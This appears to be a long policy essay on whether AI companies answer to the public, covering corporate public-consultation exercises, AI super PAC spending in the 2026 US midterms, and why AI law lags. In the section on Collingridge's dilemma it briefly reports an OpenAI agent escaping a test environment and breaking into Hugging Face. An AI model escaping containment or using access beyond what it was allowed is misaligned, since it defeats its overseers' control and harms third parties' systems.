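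The complaint is mostly fair, though the evidence was weaker than he suggests. The experiment compared two small models, found one modest improvement, and tested a format that Anthropic has since abandoned. Nobody could write a text like the new constitution by voting on single sentences, but people could have voted on its main choices. A company that wanted a mandate would have found a way to ask them, for example, how far Claude should defer to Anthropic.

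### OpenAI and the Model Spec

OpenAI began consulting the public at about the same time. OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a pilot in June 2023 in which the Collective Intelligence Project used online surveys to find out which risks from AI most concerned the US public. The organisers meant the ranking to inform OpenAI's safety tests and its criteria for releasing models. This was an unusually ambitious question, since a release decision matters far more to bystanders than how a chatbot talks to its users does. But a ranking of worries doesn't determine how much of any risk is acceptable, so OpenAI would still have had to decide that.

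A month earlier, OpenAI had launched a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave outside teams grants to experiment with democratic processes. The trade publication OODA Loop reported that OpenAI later set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader input into its Model Spec, the company's counterpart to Claude's constitution.

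OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the results of a larger effort. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own languages. OpenAI gave each person 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible responses to each, and asked them to rank the responses and explain why. It didn't ask them to read the Spec.

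OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it looks, because it measures agreement with one model's reading of a document that OpenAI describes as underspecified. OpenAI also chose the prompts. It had already trained the model on human preference data, and that training, rather than the Spec, may explain some of the agreement.

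Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. According to LLMBase, an AI news site, it clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences, refused to allow more tailored political content, and put off a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution about politics. Participants had judged one conversation at a time, and a reply that seems harmless in one conversation could become mass persuasion when a model sends versions of it to millions of people.

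OpenAI also said that the higher a rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely the company was to adopt a proposed change to it. So the public had the least influence over OpenAI's own rules, which nobody else could change. OpenAI listed "legitimacy concerns" among the study's limits, because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated parts. It didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI presents collective alignment as work in progress and says it is investing in it, so later rounds may fix some of these problems.

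### How much power moved?

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose grading such exercises with Democracy Levels, which measure how much of a decision has passed from a company, or any other body that decides alone, to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

- L0: the company decides alone.
- L1: a public process informs the company. The company starts it when it likes, picks the topic, and interprets the results as it sees fit.
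- L2: the process produces a finished decision, such as a set of rules. It takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria that it laid down beforehand.
- L3: the decision binds the company, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed topic.
- L4: binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions, for example when the company is about to deploy a new model.
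- L5: democratic bodies also control when and how such processes take place, with checks and balances among them.

Ovadya and colleagues put both the Anthropic experiment and Meta's Community Forums on AI at L1. Meta intended the forums to be representative of the public, but they only inform its policies and products. Ovadya and colleagues don't grade OpenAI's two surveys, but both fit their definition of L1.

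| Exercise | Who set the question | Who took part | Did the answer bind the company? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | No | L1 |
| OpenAI's risk survey, 2023 | OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project | Members of the US public | No | L1 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | No | L1 |
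| Meta's Community Forums | Meta | People meant to represent the public | No | L1 |

Companies can reach higher levels. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because Meta has to carry out those rulings, although the board's wider policy advice is only L1. The board is Meta's most binding arrangement, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Meta remains free to do as it likes under its most representative arrangement.

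Anthropic could have reached L2 without giving up much. It would have had to decide beforehand how it would edit the public's statements and on what grounds it would reject them, and then adopt whatever survived. But a company would be unwise to bind itself to the outcome of a first experiment. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels with a process that isn't good enough, and they would also check whether participants were well informed and had time to deliberate. The Americans on Polis voted on one another's statements but couldn't discuss them, and the organisers didn't show them examples of how a model behaves. The excuse that this was a first experiment gets weaker with every exercise that stays at L1.

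All of this also concerns a narrow set of decisions. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects third parties who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. Three of the four exercises in the table can't show that any company was willing to share a decision like that, and the risk survey asked only for a list of concerns. Huang and colleagues didn't address public input into how a company is run, and they warn that their work could do harm by distracting people from it.

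### A thousand people and everyone else

Claude and ChatGPT have users all over the world, so a panel of Americans is an odd choice to represent the public. Anthropic called it a manageable first step and acknowledged that the sample wasn't globally representative. OpenAI did better by including people from 19 countries, but it required them to read English, which excludes most people.

Better sampling wouldn't give a developer a mandate. A well-drawn sample of 1,000 people can estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But the sample's resemblance to the public, in Pitkin's sense, doesn't authorize the company to act for the public. Huang and colleagues seem to accept this, as they avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public as a whole. A citizens' assembly has a stronger claim to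 authorization when a public body sets it up and has to respond to it.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation overlaps with existing democratic institutions, that it uses a lot of resources and so leads to injustices, and that it can create moral oversights of its own. He would prefer to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions.

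Himmelreich's point about the burden of consultation is strong if the plan is to consult people about everything. Voting on 34 statements takes little time, but proper deliberation takes days, which are harder to spare for people with small children or two jobs. His claim that consultation is redundant is less convincing, at least for the United States, where Congress had set no safety tests for developers to duplicate. Still, his alternative addresses the source of the problem better than a company forum does, because a forum gets its powers from the company it is supposed to guide, whereas a regulator gets them from a legislature.

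To the similar objection that governments should simply regulate, Ovadya and colleagues answer that regulation is essential but not enough, since companies know more about their systems and can act faster, some governments are undemocratic, and AI crosses borders. These are good reasons for companies to consult people as well as obey the law. They also tell companies that sharing some decisions would cost much less than complying with new regulation or being broken up under antitrust law. That may persuade executives, but it gives everyone else a reason to check what a company hopes to avoid by holding a forum.

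### Why ask, then?

Consulting people can improve a decision even if it gives nobody the right to make that decision. A doctor who listens to her patients will probably make better diagnoses, but listening doesn't license her to practise. Democratic theorists such as Hélène Landemore defend democracy partly because it can produce better decisions, arguing that many people together can know things that a few would miss.

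The exercises offer some support for this. Anthropic's constitution discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility. Members of the public asked for that focus, and the model trained on their principles showed less bias about disability. At OpenAI, a researcher who read participants' responses inferred that they would want a model to notice indirect signs that someone was suicidal. The automated method had missed this preference.

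Finding gaps in a developer's principles is a good enough reason to consult the public, even without proof that the public is wiser than the developer's staff. The 2023 experiment only compared two texts, and an Anthropic employee could have written the principle about disability without asking anyone, but no employee had. A company that wants this benefit should choose people whose lives differ from its employees', give them time and information, and ask about decisions it hasn't already made. It should also publish its reasons whenever it rejects their recommendations, so that outsiders can judge whether it listened.

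## Does wealth put AI companies beyond democratic accountability?

A company can ignore a public panel it set up itself, but it has to obey the law. The worry is that a rich enough company can get the law it wants. Scripps News reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, blamed AI "oligarchs" when he lost a congressional primary in June 2026.

Set out in steps, the worry runs:

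1. AI companies hold power over the public.
2. In a democracy, legislatures, regulators and courts are supposed to check that power.
3. Wealth lets the companies shape those bodies.
4. So the checks fail, and the companies answer to nobody.

Lazar's work on power supports the first step, and hardly anyone disputes the second. But the fourth step does not follow from the third. Doctors, farmers and trade unions all influence legislatures, which still sometimes act against them. The conclusion follows only if the companies' influence is strong enough to stop public bodies from acting when voters want them to.

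### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom offers a reason to care about accountability even if the companies behave well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if she can interfere in his choices at will, with nothing to make her take his interests into account. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a harsh order, but he could start at any time, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood.

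On this view, a developer that treats the public well out of conviction still dominates people if nobody could stop it from treating them badly. But Pettit accepts that governments may tax and punish as long as citizens can contest and control what they do. A company under effective law could therefore be very powerful without dominating anyone.

Thomas Simpson, in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017), objects that a large enough group of citizens could always band together and remove anyone's protections, so by Pettit's definition nobody is ever free. This is a good objection to treating domination as all or nothing, but it is much weaker if domination comes in degrees. The wealth argument also makes more sense if domination comes in degrees. The useful question is then how much harder the companies' resources make it for the public to stop them.

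### Power without lobbying

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued that business has power over governments even when it asks for nothing. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he pointed out that market economies leave jobs and growth to private firms, and that governments can't order those firms to invest. Officials who want to stay in office must therefore offer conditions that firms like. In his article "The Market as Prison" (1982), he described the punishment for an unwelcome reform as automatic, with no need for anyone to make a threat. Firms that expect lower profits invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government.

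Lindblom's mechanism works only if voters want what firms are offering, and many voters didn't want the investment in data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 midterms. In both Texas and Ohio, two centres of the construction boom, Democrats who campaigned on unease about the facilities beat Republican incumbents, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces much of the backlash to electricity bills.

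A town that turns away a data centre inflicts only a limited defeat on the company, which can build somewhere else, and the town gets no say over the model that would have run there. National governments are also more exposed to pressure than towns, because they worry about falling behind other countries. President Trump appeals to this worry when he insists on beating China in AI, although the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the argument "did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to.

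Control of technical information gives companies a second kind of power, one that needs no lobbying. When Anthropic (2026) announced a political donation in July, it wrote that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, which implies that they mostly can't yet. It also wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that it had released the model only to a limited set of defenders. The limited release was probably wise, but as in the contact-tracing case, a company settled a question of public security because it had the knowledge and owned the product. Wealth adds to this power, since an agency that wanted to check such claims would need expensive computers and the same specialists the companies are trying to hire.

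Reliance on a company's products could also protect it, because officials will hesitate to punish a firm whose software runs their hospitals. So far there is better evidence that governments will override a company than that they are afraid to. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's most powerful model. Anthropic then had to restrict access for everyone, as the Los Angeles Times reported. An order from the executive is a crude form of democratic control, but Anthropic had to comply with it, which shows that the company was still subject to the state. Governments may become less willing to override companies as more public services come to depend on a few models.

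### Lobbying: the Colorado case

Companies also pay for access to officials. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Google gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration while it was asking for exemptions that would let it train AI on copyrighted material. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave the same amount, and Microsoft gave $750,000. These sums are trivial for such companies, and they don't prove that anybody changed a policy. In WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, said that political spending helps decide "who is at the table" when legislators write new laws.

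In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI discrimination. The law covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and it required the companies that build or use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but industry groups fought it. In August 2025, after talks over who should be liable for a discriminatory system broke down, legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026. Nobody could use the law in the meantime, and the delay gave opponents another legislative session to narrow it.

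Counting the lobbyists who worked on a bill, as critics of the industry like to do, wouldn't show how much of this was AI developers' doing. Lobbyists in Colorado can register to support, oppose, amend or monitor a bill. The law also applied to employers, banks and hospitals that use AI, so many of the lobbyists probably represented clients that had never built a model. Governor Jared Polis also had reservations when he signed the bill, and he asked legislators to revise it before it took effect.

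The Colorado case supports only the claim that organised opposition, much of it from business, helped to delay a law that an elected legislature had already passed. It doesn't show that AI companies could have delayed the law if the governor had wanted it, and the law concerned discrimination more than the catastrophic risks of frontier systems. One of the law's architects, Manny Rutinel, won a seat in Congress in 2026 after making his record on AI central to his campaign.

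### What the money bought in 2026

Elections are the easiest channel to measure, because US law requires political committees to report much of what they spend. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the midterms. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.)

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic stress that the networks are independent of them.

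The totals below come from a syndicated report that NDTV Profit published after the election. The filings come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two Citation Needed pages where the researcher Molly White compiles reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

| Network | Reported total | Spent for or against federal candidates, in filings | Backed candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
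| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | $37.3 million in 50 races, by late November | 41 of 48, with two races then uncalled |
| Public First | Over $63 million, by its own numbers | $23.3 million in 14 races, by 22 October | 10 of 17 |

The two sets of figures differ because White's pages count only direct spending for or against particular candidates for Congress. They leave out state races, such as the campaign for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds. They also leave out salaries, consultants and general campaigns about AI. These items probably explain most of the $17 million gap for Leading the Future.

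Part of Public First's $40 million gap must come from timing, since the filings don't cover the last days of the campaign. The rest may come from the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which campaigns on AI policy and doesn't have to name its donors. Scripps News reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, and Anthropic says its gifts can't be used to influence any candidate's election. If both are right, the group had only about $40 million left for elections, so its figure of $63 million probably includes public education or money it raised later.

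Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times the two networks' combined total. According to Miller and colleagues, he spent about $224 million of that supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost all the statewide races.

### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but that gap doesn't show that the opponents of regulation spent their money better. A committee can get a high win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. If it gave money to 48 incumbents whose party always wins by 30 points, it would have a nearly perfect record without having changed any result.

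Leading the Future did something close to this, spending about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White, in *Election results*, deals with the problem by sorting races before scoring them. She counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party. She lists money for the favourite in safer races separately, as backing a likely winner.

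Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. In the general election, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. She lost after two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her by Stan's count, or $5.2 million according to later filings. House candidates in Montana and North Carolina also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each.

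The group concentrated on the primaries, which decide who represents a safe seat. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, drawing on TechCrunch, puts its spending on primaries at $27.38 million and explains that the group thought money had more effect there because fewer people know the candidates. Al Olszewski, a Republican in Montana, lost his primary by 30 points after one of the group's committees bought $877,000 of ads for his opponent. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times. He might have lost without the ads, since 30 points is a large margin to attribute to advertising.

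The ads are a better reason for concern, because most of them, from both networks, didn't mention AI. One praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, and another quoted Trump's praise for a Utah Republican. A voter couldn't tell from these ads that the election had anything to do with AI, so the winners can hardly claim that she authorized their views on it.

Spending on safe seats can still buy influence, because a safe incumbent will be in Congress for years and may remember who helped. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center predicted to Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely going to pay off" in the new Congress, but the early signs are mixed. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, called for federal guardrails after the network had spent $1.1 million on him.

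### The fight over Alex Bores

In one race the two networks fought each other directly. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, and he was running for an open seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. Public First spent $13.2 million for him in the filings, or about $15 million in press reports. (A separate committee that supported Bores, Dream NYC, spent $1.7 million, which may account for the difference.)

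Bores lost, although his side had spent far more. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent its money without getting an opponent of regulation. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks the spending was mainly a message to everyone already in office. She argued that the network wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of taking political risks on AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

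Intimidation is hard to test for, because a bill that a frightened legislator never introduces leaves no trace. But plenty of defiance was visible. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" after the primary. OpenAI's own employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

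### What the voters did

Democrats won control of Congress partly because of anger about data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Dozens of the winners had campaigned against the technology industry. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling that the Daily Caller cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

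These figures don't show that AI decided the election. HR NEWS noted just before polling day that voters didn't yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes, and people will call many things a major factor if a pollster asks about each one. Democrats also had an unpopular president to run against. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and state races with ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The group wants Democrats to keep running these ads, so it has a reason to make them look important. Still, campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, and a great many concluded that voters wanted to hear this one.

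The claim that wealth lets AI companies answer to nobody is false as it stands. Voters have elected critics of the industry over its objections, which is enough to refute the claim. Courts can act against the companies too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Its wealth helped, since a poorer company might not have survived the payment, but it still had to answer for what it had done. New York also enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, while Leading the Future was already campaigning against the act's co-author.

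### Is it different if the money favours regulation?

Much of the objection to Andreessen's millions applies equally to Anthropic's. In both cases, a few rich people and companies get a louder voice than other citizens, pay for ads that don't mention their purpose, and send some of the money through nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

Anthropic can reply that it kept its own $40 million out of elections. But money given for one purpose frees other money for another, and Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's staff also gave directly. White's page lists about $3.2 million under the company's name, all of it personal gifts from employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

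The aims do differ, and this matters because the argument concludes that the checks fail. Spending money to get a regulator set up doesn't make the checks fail in the way that spending it to block one does. Anthropic says it wants, among other things, independent evaluation of frontier models, civil penalties, and some way for governments to slow or block a dangerous release. If Congress passed these measures, Anthropic would have to obey them even if it later changed its mind, and the public would depend less on its goodwill.

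Anthropic still deserves some scrutiny, for two reasons. First, a company that pays to promote regulation influences which regulation people discuss. Critics whom White mentions suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would benefit its business, and some of its proposals, such as tighter controls on chip exports, would also hold back foreign competitors, though that doesn't make them bad proposals. Second, by Pettit's reasoning, if the campaign for oversight depends on one developer's money, the public's protection is partly a favour from that developer, which could stop paying. The remedy in both cases is to have other funders and to judge the proposals without regard to who paid for the ads.

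White told WYSU (2026) that the two networks' antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The networks do not cancel each other out, because both promote AI. Voters who would prefer that nobody build frontier systems had no comparable network. The closest was Guardrails Alliance, a group with support from tech workers that wants strict safety rules, and it reported less than $400,000 in cash in July.

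### Keeping a bill from reaching a vote

Political money can be used to block laws as well as to win elections. "Two Faces of Power" (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) pointed out that people also exercise power by keeping an issue off the agenda, so that nobody has to vote on it. This is fairly cheap in the US Congress, where most bills need a majority in the House, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these stages, for instance by persuading 41 senators not to vote to end debate.

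Win rates and exit polls don't measure the power to stop or weaken a bill. Leading the Future could have lost every competitive race and still had enough allies to do either. The network understands this well, and after the election its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, observed that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

But the same Senate rules hamper Leading the Future, whose national rulebook would also need 60 votes. Public First can use the Senate to protect state laws from being overridden. The Senate rules favour existing law, which for now means few federal limits on developers and a growing number of state ones. The industry has noticed that the new limits are coming from the states. By August 2026 more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state-level races, according to a Tech Oversight Project count in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

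Some forms of accountability don't need 60 votes. The party that controls a chamber also controls its committees, which can call executives to testify and demand their documents. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, warned technology executives after the election that they would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. In Bovens's terms, such hearings and subpoenas would give the public information and a forum for questioning the companies. Imposing consequences would mostly still require a new law or a court, where the companies' money can do the most to protect them.

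## Does the law lag behind AI, and why?

Money can help to stop a bill, but the usual explanation for the shortage of AI laws is more innocent. Technology moves faster than legislatures, people say, so the law is bound to fall behind. If they are right, the emergency that excuses developers for deciding on everyone's behalf may never end, because no public body could catch up with them.

### An old complaint

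The American sociologist William Ogburn named this idea "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He separated a society's material culture, such as its tools and machines, from its customs, beliefs and laws. He argued that material culture tends to change first, and that the lag is the uncomfortable period before the rest adjusts. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Workers lost fingers and limbs in American factories for decades before states began to pass workers' compensation laws around 1910.

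The example fits the theory less well than it seems. New York's legislature passed a compulsory compensation law in 1910, and the state's highest court struck it down the next year. The legislators had already responded to the machinery, but the judges disagreed with them about employers' rights. Another sociologist, C. Wright Mills, later complained that talk of cultural lag disguises judgments as statements about timing, since saying that the law is behind assumes a view of where it ought to be.

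David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His dilemma has two horns:

- An information problem. Nobody can easily predict a technology's effects until people have developed it extensively and use it widely.
- A power problem. By that time the technology has become entrenched, and it is difficult to control or change.

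The information problem is severe for frontier systems, because even their developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Few legislators in 2021 would have thought to write a rule for an incident like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

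The power problem affects some AI models more than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it overnight, which nobody can do with a motorway. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes Anthropic doing this when the government imposed export controls on its newest models. But if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the copies stay in use even if the law later prohibits them. Even a hosted model becomes harder to restrict once hospitals and employers have reorganised their work around it.

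Collingridge wanted people to keep technologies flexible and proceed in small steps, so that mistakes would be easy to correct. He didn't conclude that governments should ban technologies early or give up on controlling them. For AI, his approach favours duties to report accidents and keep models easy to withdraw, rather than detailed predictions of harm.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, helped popularize the phrase "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, he gave two causes: many laws are written as if technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have been getting slower.

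Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, wrote for Technology Liberation Front (2018) that Collingridge's dilemma is essentially the pacing problem restated. But a parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem and still wouldn't know what to put in them, which is Collingridge's information problem.

People use the pacing problem to argue for opposite policies. Thierer thinks it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. Democratic congressman Scott Peters wants Congress to legislate "before this technology outruns us", as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

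### Sixty-three months for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious example for people who think the law can't keep up with AI. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The member states' governments agreed on their version in December 2022, the European Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023, and the two agreed on a common text that December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began a year later. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, a little over 63 months after the proposal.

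METR, an organisation that tests AI models, offers one way to express how much AI changed in that time. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It then works out the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate it doubled 9.8 times while the EU was legislating, so that models could manage tasks roughly 900 times as long. (The doublings have come faster since 2024, so the true figure is probably higher.)

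A doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete makes a rule in the Act obsolete only if the rule depends on task length. A duty to report serious accidents works the same way whether a model can handle a one-minute task or a one-day task. METR's measure also concerns skill at software, and only at 50% reliability, so it doesn't track how dangerous or persuasive a model is.

Some rules do become outdated as models improve. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. As developers train models more efficiently, new models below that threshold may be as capable as older ones above it. The legislators foresaw this and let the Commission adjust the threshold without a new law.

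The Commission's way of classifying AI systems did go out of date. Its 2021 proposal sorted them by intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter wasn't. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a system that will write a poem or screen a job applicant has no single purpose to sort by. The governments' version, agreed six days later, already mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the details for the Commission to work out. Parliament added duties for the developers of such models the following June, and the final Act has a chapter on them.

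A single product forced a large change, and legislators agreed on it within about a year. Much of the difficulty was political. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models, when French and German companies were building them.

Legislators also chose part of the delay. Of the 1,929 days, 731 came after the Act entered into force, to give companies and regulators time to prepare. This two-year wait may have been longer than necessary, but the technology did not require it.

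### Faster governments

China regulated generative AI in four months. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. The final measures took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The regulator could move faster because it already had rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. But the synthetic media rules had taken effect only in January, and within months China needed a second set for much the same technology.

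China's regulator could move quickly because it didn't have to win over an elected legislature. It listened to some objections, and the final rules exempt services that aren't offered to the public. But the rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese voters can't remove the officials who decide what that means. China shows that a government can write AI rules quickly, but an agency that doesn't answer to voters has the same problem of authorization as an AI company.

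California is a better model for democracies. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, a law on frontier developers, in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. These dates slightly understate how long California took, since Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill of Wiener's in 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took almost 23 months, still about a third of the EU's time.

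Other states soon followed. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a frontier safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a technology trade group's count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of these have little to do with frontier systems, but enacting 131 laws in a year is evidence against the claim that legislatures can't respond to AI.

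### Meanwhile, in Congress

The complaint that law is slow fits the US Congress best. Before either chamber votes on a bill, a committee normally holds hearings on it and amends it. Many of the dates below come from Broadband Breakfast.

- September 2024: the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills, as Axios (2024) reported.
- 1 July 2025: the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
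- 11 December 2025: President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- 4 June 2026: Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act.
- 25 June 2026: the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, a vote that Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office announced in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026).
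- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill tracker, shows no action on it by early September beyond its referral to committees.
- 19 November 2026: after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stronger state laws stand.
- 1 December 2026: Obernolte still hadn't agreed to the revisions, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

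As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its drafters therefore split it into 11 bills, and that 11 bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July. The committee's record, House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, lists only the ten from June. An eleventh may be another of Obernolte's bills, which the committee approved on 21 July. Some of the ten, such as the "NSF AI Education Act of 2025", are older than the draft they supposedly came from.

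None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" but still hoped for a floor vote in December. If a bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start again.

### Four explanations

People who say that the law is slow may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different remedy.

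**Slow procedure.** Eight committees are a lot, and Congress had little time. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted only 33 days left that year after 21 July when both chambers would be working. But Congress can act quickly. In September 2026 senators introduced a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Both chambers had passed it by 1 December. Opponents quoted in Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) complained that it had skipped the usual committee hearings and would speed up the building of AI data centres. The work took longer than those three months, since Congress had argued about permits for years, but the usual procedure did not hold the bill up once enough members wanted it.

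One reason the law lags behind AI is that regulators lack expertise. They can't supervise AI they don't understand, and Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, argues that they need skilled people most of all. The federal government is weak in this area. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously to establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government, but postponed changes to its funding. The center's director left in July after three months in the job.

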